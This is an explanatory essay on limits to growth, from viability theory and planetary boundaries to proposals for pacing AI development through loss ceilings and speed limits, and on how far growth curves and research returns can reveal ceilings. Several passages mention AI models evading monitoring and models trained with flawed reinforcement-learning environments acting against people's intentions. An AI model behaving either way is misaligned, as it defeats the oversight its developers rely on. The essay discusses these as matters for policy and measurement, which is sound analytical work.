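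Computation could run out before a civilisation reached that end. If Krauss and Starkman's limit on future computation is right, even a row of 400 switches, enough to store about 50 letters of text, could never go through all its states. A civilisation with more memory than that might still repeat itself by choice or habit, but the number of possible states wouldn't force it to.

Novelty at technological maturity would no longer be part of self-reinforcing growth. Capability would have almost no room left to rise, so new things would add variety without speeding up later development. A steady supply of new things is therefore weak evidence that technology is far from its limit.

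## Limits that people impose on growth

People can also limit growth on purpose. Such a limit holds only if someone has the means to slow the process in time and chooses to use them. The people who impose it don't have to agree on where the process should end up, just as drivers heading for different towns can accept the same speed limit.

### Staying inside without an end state

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of viability problems, which he set out in his book *Viability Theory* (1991). A viability problem has a set of permitted states, a law for how the state changes, and a range of actions available at each moment. Solving it means finding out whether some course of action keeps the system inside the permitted set forever. Optimal control, a more familiar approach, scores every path and looks for the best one, while viability theory only has to distinguish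 permitted states from forbidden ones.

The viability kernel is the set of permitted starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in the permitted set indefinitely. If a system starts in a permitted state outside the kernel, it will eventually leave the permitted set whatever anyone does.

Suppose a quantity x grows at 10% a year, and people can brake it by at most 5 units a year:

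dx/dt = 0.1x − u, with u between 0 and 5

Suppose too that any x from 0 to 100 is permitted. A test that goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo applies only at the edges of this range, and requires that at each edge some available action can stop the system from moving outwards. The test fails at x = 100, where growth adds 10 units a year and the brake removes at most 5. It also fails at every lower ceiling above 50, but passes at 50, where growth adds exactly 5. The viability kernel therefore runs from 0 to 50.

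Above 50, even with the brake fully on, the excess over 50 grows by 10% a year.

| Starting x | Years to reach 100 with no brake | Years to reach 100 with full brake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 9.2 | never |
| 50 | 6.9 | never |
| 51 | 6.7 | 39 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A process that starts at 51 cannot be held below the limit of 100, but it can take 39 years to get there. The limit therefore sets a deadline for braking, even though nobody has chosen a target. If x starts at 10 and nobody brakes, it passes 50 after 16 years and 100 after 23, so people who wait until it reaches the limit act seven years too late. Raising the limit to 1,000 would not change the deadline, which depends on the level at which growth exceeds what the brake can offset. If the brake took five years to work, people would have to decide by year 11, when x was only about 30. If growth were 20% a year,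 the kernel would end at 25, which x would pass in less than five years.

If the brake can strengthen over time, people can contain growth from a higher starting point. Suppose its maximum force starts at 5 units a year and rises by 5% annually, and the limit is 100. People can then keep the process within the limit from any starting value up to 75. From 75, x rises to 100 in about 14 years, then falls as the brake becomes stronger than the growth.

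Below the deadline, one group might prefer x to stay at 20 and another might prefer it to swing between 10 and 40, and both can accept the ceiling. Aubin also studied a minimal style of regulation that leaves the controls alone until the system reaches the edge of the kernel. This is risky in this example, because holding x at 50 takes all 5 units of the brake, and one upward push would make the limit impossible to keep. Holding x at 40 takes 4 units and leaves one in reserve.

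### Lines around a safe space

The best-known attempt to set limits without an optimum is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed in 2009. They chose nine processes, including climate change, freshwater use, ocean acidification and the flow of nitrogen from fertiliser, and looked for a safe limit on each. They wanted to keep the Earth in roughly the condition of the past 11,700 years, in which farming and cities developed. The framework doesn't specify an ideal population, economy or way of life. Any society that stays within the limits is in what the group called the "safe operating space".

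People can cross these limits and have, so they are not boundaries in the strict sense. An assessment led by Katherine Richardson in 2023 found that people had crossed six of the nine. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added ocean acidification as the seventh. Only the limits on ozone loss and airborne particles had not been crossed. The limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the atmosphere now contains more than 420. Getting back within a limit is harder than staying within it. For carbon dioxide, whether people can do it depends on how fast they can remove the gas as well as how fast they stop adding it.

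Critics object mainly to where the limits are set. In a 2012 review for the Breakthrough Institute, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued that six of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. Deforestation, for instance, does more harm as it increases, but much of the harm is local, and there may be no level at which the whole planet suddenly changes. That would make the choice of limit fairly arbitrary. The nitrogen limit supports this criticism. The 2009 paper set it at 35 million tonnes a year, a quarter of what people were then fixing from the air, and called this a first guess. A 2015 update raised it to 62 million.

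The framework's defenders reply that they deliberately put each line at the cautious end of the scientific uncertainty. That is reasonable, but it means each line's position reflects how much risk they would accept as well as what they know about the Earth.

### A ceiling with a condition attached

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to discuss limits on their own feedback loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His argument resembles the example of the strengthening brake. It requires only the belief that risk prevention will improve if people give it time, without requiring a view about how capable AI should finally become.

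In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should compare their models' pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which large language models first learn to predict text, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of checking models' alignment to keep getting less reliable. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is the same measure on another scale). Developers would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Developers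 now often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and one example of a milestone is a successor to that method.

This proposal uses the loss value as the boundary and the milestone as the condition for moving it. The milestone is a target, but for research on monitoring rather than for AI. Until developers meet it, the limit works as a ceiling, although press reports called the proposal a speed limit. The long-run effect on growth depends on how soon developers meet the milestones. The limits hardly slow them if they meet each one within a month, but the first limit becomes permanent if they never meet its milestone.

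That second possibility worries some supporters of slowing down. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. The post itself raises a problem with measuring loss per token. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split text into more of them. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 units on the same passage. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, while one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. Without a correction, the second model would seem closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better. OpenAI staff replied that the correction isn't hard to make.

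### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for doing them well. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while allowing its o3, which had a higher loss but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most, which would mean that limiting loss does not limit capability.

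Companies could also game the measure, since some changes to training make loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to decide whether an unusual way of splitting text or a new training objective was gaming or ordinary research.

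The last drawback Kaplan gives is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In this way, limiting one quantity could make the unrestricted part of the process more dangerous.

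Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These correspond loosely to the level, the brake and the growth rate in the worked example. All three matter for deciding whether people can still control the process, while loss relates mainly to the level. Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies, because they can't otherwise test unreleased models. These proposals don't yet form a boundary, because the measures have no agreed values.

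### Limits on speed

Anthropic has adopted a limit that restricts speed. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, which lengthens every cycle of improvement. The company also made a one-time postponement of its next model's pretraining, from November to January.

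A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, even if training took no time. Like any minimum generation time, it sets no ceiling on capability. It would also slow development only slightly at present. If a generation takes three months, two more weeks lengthen it by about 16%. The wait would have a much larger effect if AI shortened the cycle to a few days, which Amodei (2026) wants to prevent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among Amodei's five principles for legislation.

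In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable, for example by cutting it from 66% to 20%. This would slow research at once, but research would speed up again as the company added computing power. Once the company had 3.3 times as much, 20% of it would support as much research as 66% had before. To keep research from growing, the permitted share would have to keep falling.

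Most of these limits leave something free to accumulate. If companies stop training better models but go on discovering better training methods, the unused discoveries build up. If these discoveries doubled potential capability every six months, then after two years the first company to break the limit, or to steal the methods, could jump sixteenfold. In viability terms, the state includes the stored discoveries as well as the capability of existing models, so a process can be well within the limit on models but already outside the kernel. Larsen and colleagues would restrict the discoveries too. They still support a loss limit without that restriction, because it would gain time, and because the build-up does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

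The strength of a limit depends on who agrees to it. A company can choose not to start a training run, but it can't stop its competitors from starting one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement.

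### Whether a limit presupposes a view of the good

One could object that this approach still assumes a target without stating it. Choosing a limit requires deciding what is worth avoiding, and that decision involves a view of what is good.

The limits people set depend partly on their values. In 2023 Rockström and a larger group published a second set of limits for the Earth. For the same climate, they put the safe limit for global warming at 1.5 °C, but lowered it to 1 °C if people also count significant harm to those most exposed as unacceptable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also say openly that they would rather restrict some harmless computing than miss some that speeds up AI. Someone waiting for a cure that AI might find could reasonably prefer the opposite error.

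A view about what to avoid is much less specific than a view about where to end up. Suppose three people rank five possible futures and disagree about which is best, but all rank the same one last. They can agree to forbid that future and still disagree about the other four. This would not work if one of them ranked it first. The difference between a limit and a target also shrinks as the limit forbids more futures, since a limit that permits only one is a target.

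A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can agree to a limit and then find that keeping it excludes a future they wanted. In the worked example, someone who wants x to settle at 80 might accept a ceiling of 100. But the brake can hold x only at 50 or below, so enforcing the ceiling forever also rules out 80. People need to know the kernel to know what they are accepting, and nobody can yet calculate it for AI.

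People's disagreements about what is good also affect when they want to change a limit. Two developers might accept the same limit on loss, even though one hopes to lift it within months and the other hopes to keep it for decades. Deciding whether a monitoring milestone is good enough means judging how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and as Larsen and colleagues point out, Pachocki doesn't specify who would decide.

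## What growth curves can show

Anyone who wants to slow a process in time needs some idea of how far along it is. The usual evidence is a record of its growth so far. Such a record shows how fast the process has grown but rarely reveals a limit, because growth curves can look almost identical early on and still end very differently.

### Curves that begin alike

A quantity at 1% of its ceiling on a logistic curve grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential with the same k. If k = 0.1, it grows 9.9% a year instead of 10%. The table follows three quantities that start at 1 with this k.

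| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 46 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| 69 | 498 | 991 | 992 |

After 23 years, the quantity with the lowest ceiling has grown almost tenfold and is less than 1% behind the others. Few historical statistics are accurate enough to show that difference. After 46 years it is 9% behind, but a forecaster who doesn't know k in advance could remove most of the gap by fitting an exponential with a slightly lower k. The difference is obvious only in year 69, when the quantity is halfway to its ceiling. Even then, a quantity with a ceiling of a million looks the same as one with no ceiling.

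A forecaster who is sure that growth is logistic can work out the ceiling from how much growth has slowed. If growth was 10% a year when the quantity was tiny and is now g, the ceiling is A/(1 − g/10%), where A is the present level. If growth has slowed to 9.9%, the ceiling is 100 times the present level, but an error of up to 0.1 percentage points either way in the measured rate could put it anywhere from 50 times the present level to infinity. If growth has slowed to 5%, the ceiling is twice the present level, and the same error only moves it between 1.96 and 2.04 times.

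In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis studied such errors by adding random noise to data generated from logistic curves and fitting new logistic curves to the results, many thousands of times. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. But one must already have a rough idea of the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the curve.

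Debecker and Modis also knew that their data came from logistic curves, which nobody knows about real data. Suppose a quantity has grown from 1 to 100 while its growth rate fell from 10% to 5%. At least three kinds of curve fit those sizes and growth rates.

| Level | Logistic, ceiling 199 | Gompertz, ceiling 10,000 | dA/dt = kA^0.85, no ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
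| 10 | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | never reached | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Data from the middle of the period would help test the logistic curve. A growth rate of 9.5% at level 10 would favour it, and one near 7% would exclude it. But the other two curves differ by less than half a percentage point at that level, and only one of them has a ceiling.

### Infinite people and vanishing oil

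In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a curve fitted to estimates of world population over about two thousand years. They found that population had been almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before 13 November 2026, the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

The formula matched the actual population well for a long time. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. But it gives 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The date of the singularity has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

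The problem was visible much earlier in growth rates. Under the formula, population should have been growing by 2.7% a year in 1990 and faster each year after that, but actual growth had peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had been slowing since. The population level stayed close to the curve for decades after the growth rate had diverged from it, partly because population had been slightly ahead of the formula. Two thousand years of data had contained no sign of the slowdown, which began within a few years of the paper's publication.

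In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted the future of American oil production by drawing a curve that rose, peaked and fell again. The area under the curve had to equal all the oil people would ever extract, which he took from geologists' estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels. The higher estimate put the peak around 1970.

U.S. crude oil production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and has since exceeded 13 million barrels a day. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels in total.

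Hubbert had a physical reason for his ceiling and an independent estimate of its height, and Modis has neither for technology in general. But the estimate was of recoverable oil, which depends on technology as well as geology. Hubbert's correct date for the peak seemed to confirm the whole curve, including the part that turned out wrong. The amount of oil underground is finite, so production must eventually decline, but the 1970 peak gave no good indication of how much oil people would extract in total.

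### Twelve thousand years of output

World output has a much longer record. David Roodman modelled it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, random shocks carry forward, so a plague or a run of inventions changes the level from which all later growth starts. A simple fit would treat these departures from its curve as errors with no effect on later growth. With Roodman's approach, one can calculate a range of dates for a singularity and check how surprising each period was, given the history before it.

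In Roodman's model, the median date for infinite output was 2047. He didn't expect that to happen, and took it as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the model could collapse instead of exploding. The model also underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objected mainly to the data. Most population figures for years before about 1500 are little better than guesses, and output figures are usually those guesses multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. Kremer's series, for example, has 5 million people in 5000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC, so the growth rate doubles in the second thousand years. If the population in 5000 BC was really 3.5 million, the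 growth rate was the same in both periods. Nobody could rule out an error of that size, and it is enough to create or remove an acceleration.

Garfinkel thought that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution could explain the reliable part of the record about as well as continuous acceleration could. Hanson proposed a similar alternative, a few eras of exponential growth. Although these readings agree closely about the past, continuous acceleration implies that growth should keep speeding up, while a single transition does not. Roodman's treatment of random shocks can't settle which is right, because it still needs reliable historical estimates.

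### Eight curves for AI progress

Records of AI progress cover only a few years, but researchers can test the same systems repeatedly and add new ones every few months. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compared eight curves on four measures. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Another was the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The other two were an index of mathematics problems and WeirdML V2, an index of machine-learning tasks.

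The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They mainly judged the curves on predictions up to six months ahead. The slowest curve was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth.

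Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They scored higher from the start, and their line rose roughly two to three times as steeply. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data weren't enough to determine a precise growth rate.

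On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well.

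None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so comparing them could not have shown that a curve with a ceiling fits better. The acceleration is evidence that these measures were not already levelling off. It provides little evidence about a more distant ceiling, or even one fairly close by, because explosive growth with a ceiling keeps accelerating in percentage terms until it is halfway to that ceiling.

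In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (early 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fit an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point, after which progress slows, had already passed. They offered this less as a forecast than as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile. If they were right about the inflection point, the logarithm of the time horizon should have been rising more and more slowly. Epoch AI's comparison in April 2026 found no such slowdown. Its best fit for reasoning models was a straight line, steeper than the one for earlier models.

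Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which curve is used. Epoch AI found that the leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 2.3 times the rate of other models, which gained 6. In another analysis, it found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. Growth in time horizons sped up by only 40%, in October.

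A record of the best score at each date can also combine separate events. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then took the lead. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead in turn. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, perhaps by adopting the same training method at different times. Someone who saw only the overall record might think that the pace of progress had doubled twice, as it would under a strengthening feedback loop.

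The shape of the curve also depends on which models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's version of the index without the mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining models fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump with a moderate change of slope is harder to distinguish from a larger change of slope.

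### The break in pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to use pretraining losses in shared limits. OpenAI's own losses contain the sharpest break in any of these records. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that each token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, and that the model's loss is the average over all tokens in a text. Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

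Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

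One possible cause of the break is that AI had started to speed up AI research. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model that came out around March 2026, right at the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could also use computing power it had acquired in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

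Such a delay could make steady research look like a sharp acceleration. Suppose research makes enough progress to lower the loss by 0.05 every year, but none of it reaches a finished model for two years. If the backlog then arrives over six months, along with the normal progress for that period, the loss falls by 0.125 in half a year. That is a rate of 0.25 a year, five times the true pace of research.

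The earlier part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. The ratio of seven divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one, so a flat early stretch makes later improvement look more dramatic. If the loss had earlier been falling by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would have been only three and a half times as fast.

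Anthropic's losses are a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a change at another company. After Kaplan published them, METR observed that they also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference comes from the flat stretch at OpenAI, since Anthropic's loss had kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

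The measurements may also be wrong. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how its models split text into tokens. If the new method produced fewer and longer tokens, the loss per token would rise, which would flatten the earlier trend and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. Ord suspected that the whole shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out text to test on.

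More data could help separate these explanations. The loss should decline more slowly again once a backlog runs out, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep the decline fast or make it faster. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. If each doubling of compute reduced the loss by no more than before, heavier spending would be enough to explain the break.

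Two other measures, ECI and METR's own capability index, continued on their previous trends in early 2026, with no break. In an unfinished note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. A model can score higher by making better use of a long answer, even if its pretraining loss has barely changed. They hypothesize that OpenAI's progress came mainly from such improvements before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, so the total rose steadily.

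### How the measure shapes the curve

The suggestion is plausible because models with similar pretraining loss have differed in capability before. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index than GPT-4o, which had about the same loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, ECI scores at constant loss rise about half as fast as the best scores, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. A company whose loss had stopped falling could therefore still produce steadily better models.

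Loss can't fall to zero, because a model would have to give every correct token a probability of 100%, and real text contains choices that nobody could predict. When a programmer is equally likely to pick either of two names for a variable, the best possible prediction is 50% for each, which gives a loss of 0.69 on that token. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, so this linear decline must slow before then.

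It is hard to estimate where a curve will level off. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve to the losses of several hundred language models and estimated that the loss on their text could not fall below 1.69. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the same data in 2024, fitted the same curve, and got a floor of 1.82. The difference matters most for models near the floor. A loss of 1.90 could fall by another 0.21 under the first estimate, but only by 0.08 under the second.

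Accuracy on a test has a known ceiling of 100%, which can make steady progress look like saturation. In the formula Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, a model's chance of solving a problem rises along an S-curve as its ability increases. If ability rises by one unit a year, the chance of solving a certain problem might go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% over five years. The yearly gain shrinks after the third year even though ability keeps rising at the same rate.

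Epoch AI avoids this by estimating ability from many problems of different difficulty, which gives a scale with no maximum. But the formula determines both the lack of a maximum and the size of each unit, so a straight-line rise in the index without limit would not be evidence that ability could rise that way.

Time horizons have the opposite problem, because they can become infinite while ability remains limited. Suppose a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 60%. Its 50% time horizon is then infinite, even though it fails four in ten of the longest tasks. This could also happen with a narrow skill. Apart from the limit set by its display, a pocket calculator has no length of multiplication at which it starts to fail half the time, yet it can only do arithmetic.

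Equal increases on the horizon scale are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares the time people need for 228 tasks with how difficult 26 AI models found them. Among tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up when its horizon reached two minutes and slow down when it passed half an hour.

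Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the values by the same number does not change their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR had used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the best models' horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did.

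These problems are worse for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Tests could therefore show a slowdown when the models are improving as fast as before, or miss a real one.

### Levels that nobody has reached

Even perfect measurements of past growth could not settle whether a singularity will occur. In Ord's test, a quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if the integral of dA/f(A) from the present level to infinity is finite. Past data cover a finite range of levels. Under all the growth laws in question, growth through any such range takes a finite time, so whether the integral is finite depends entirely on levels above that range.

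Suppose a quantity grows from 1 to 1,000 in just under ten years, and the law dA/dt = 0.1A² fits perfectly. This growth curve is consistent with three different futures. If the law continues to hold, the quantity reaches infinity 3.7 days later. If growth instead becomes exponential at level 1,000, at the rate it has reached by then, the quantity doubles every two and a half days but never becomes infinite. If growth falls to zero at 2,000, the quantity never exceeds that level.

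A record of exponential growth is no more conclusive, because the growth rate can change later. At a constant 10% a year, a quantity takes 69 years to grow from 1 to 1,000. If its percentage growth rate then began to rise in proportion to its level, it would reach infinity ten years later.

A reason to expect a particular growth law above the observed range has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, such as how much each discovery helps with the next or how long it takes to build a factory. Ord thinks hyperbolic models can still be useful, because even if a hyperbola fits only briefly before growth reaches some limit, capability could increase by many factors of ten in that time. He expects hyperbolic growth to stop being a good description earlier than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

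## What measurements of the research process can show

An acceleration like the one Epoch AI found in AI capabilities could mean that a feedback loop is getting stronger, or only that companies are spending more on research. Suppose two technologies both double in performance every two years, one with a steady staff of 1,000 researchers and the other with a staff that grows by 7% a year. If the second staff stopped growing, progress in that technology would slow, while the first could continue at the same rate. To tell the two cases apart in advance, one needs a record of research inputs as well as results.

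### Why harder ideas need not mean a ceiling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several fields. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired.

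The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year. The total fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on whose spending they counted across the industry. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and by about 10% a year for the average firm in their sample.

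Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across the whole American economy, because new technologies might offset diminishing returns in older ones, as when people moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold despite the new technologies.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short online comment on the research, objects that it's odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first, and it's hardly surprising that this takes more people. On that count, even with 18 times as many researchers, each one now adds over a million times as much density a year as one did in the early 1970s.

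Bloom and colleagues accept that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" would be more accurately titled if it asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They measure research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a fixed staff added ten units of performance every year forever, research productivity would fall towards zero even though performance had no ceiling. One would therefore expect research productivity to decline whether or not performance was near a ceiling.

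### The dividing line at r = 1

The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, so r was about five. This estimate comes from the same data as the 18-fold fall in research productivity. Returns of five didn't cause an explosion in chips because denser chips didn't supply a proportionate number of new chip researchers, so people had to keep hiring them.

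If AI did all the research on AI software and the hardware stayed fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, so with twice the workforce it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. In the table, the first doubling takes a month.

| Returns r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
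| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Each doubling is harder than the last in all three rows. With r = 3, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months. With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in 300 days. Burtsev's reproduction number has a threshold at 1 for a similar reason.

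In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write that r is very unlikely to be exactly 1. They think people might still hold growth near a steady exponential by adding barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. This would give the process a target growth rate without a target level.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson start from earlier studies of how software efficiency grew alongside the number of researchers. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision (with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They then adjust upwards to about 1 to 4, because gains from better training, prompting and tools multiply one another and because efficiency figures leave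 out new abilities.

All of that progress happened while hardware was growing too, and researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, and the adjustments that produced it are mostly judgement. Davidson and Houlden's forecast used a median of 1.2.

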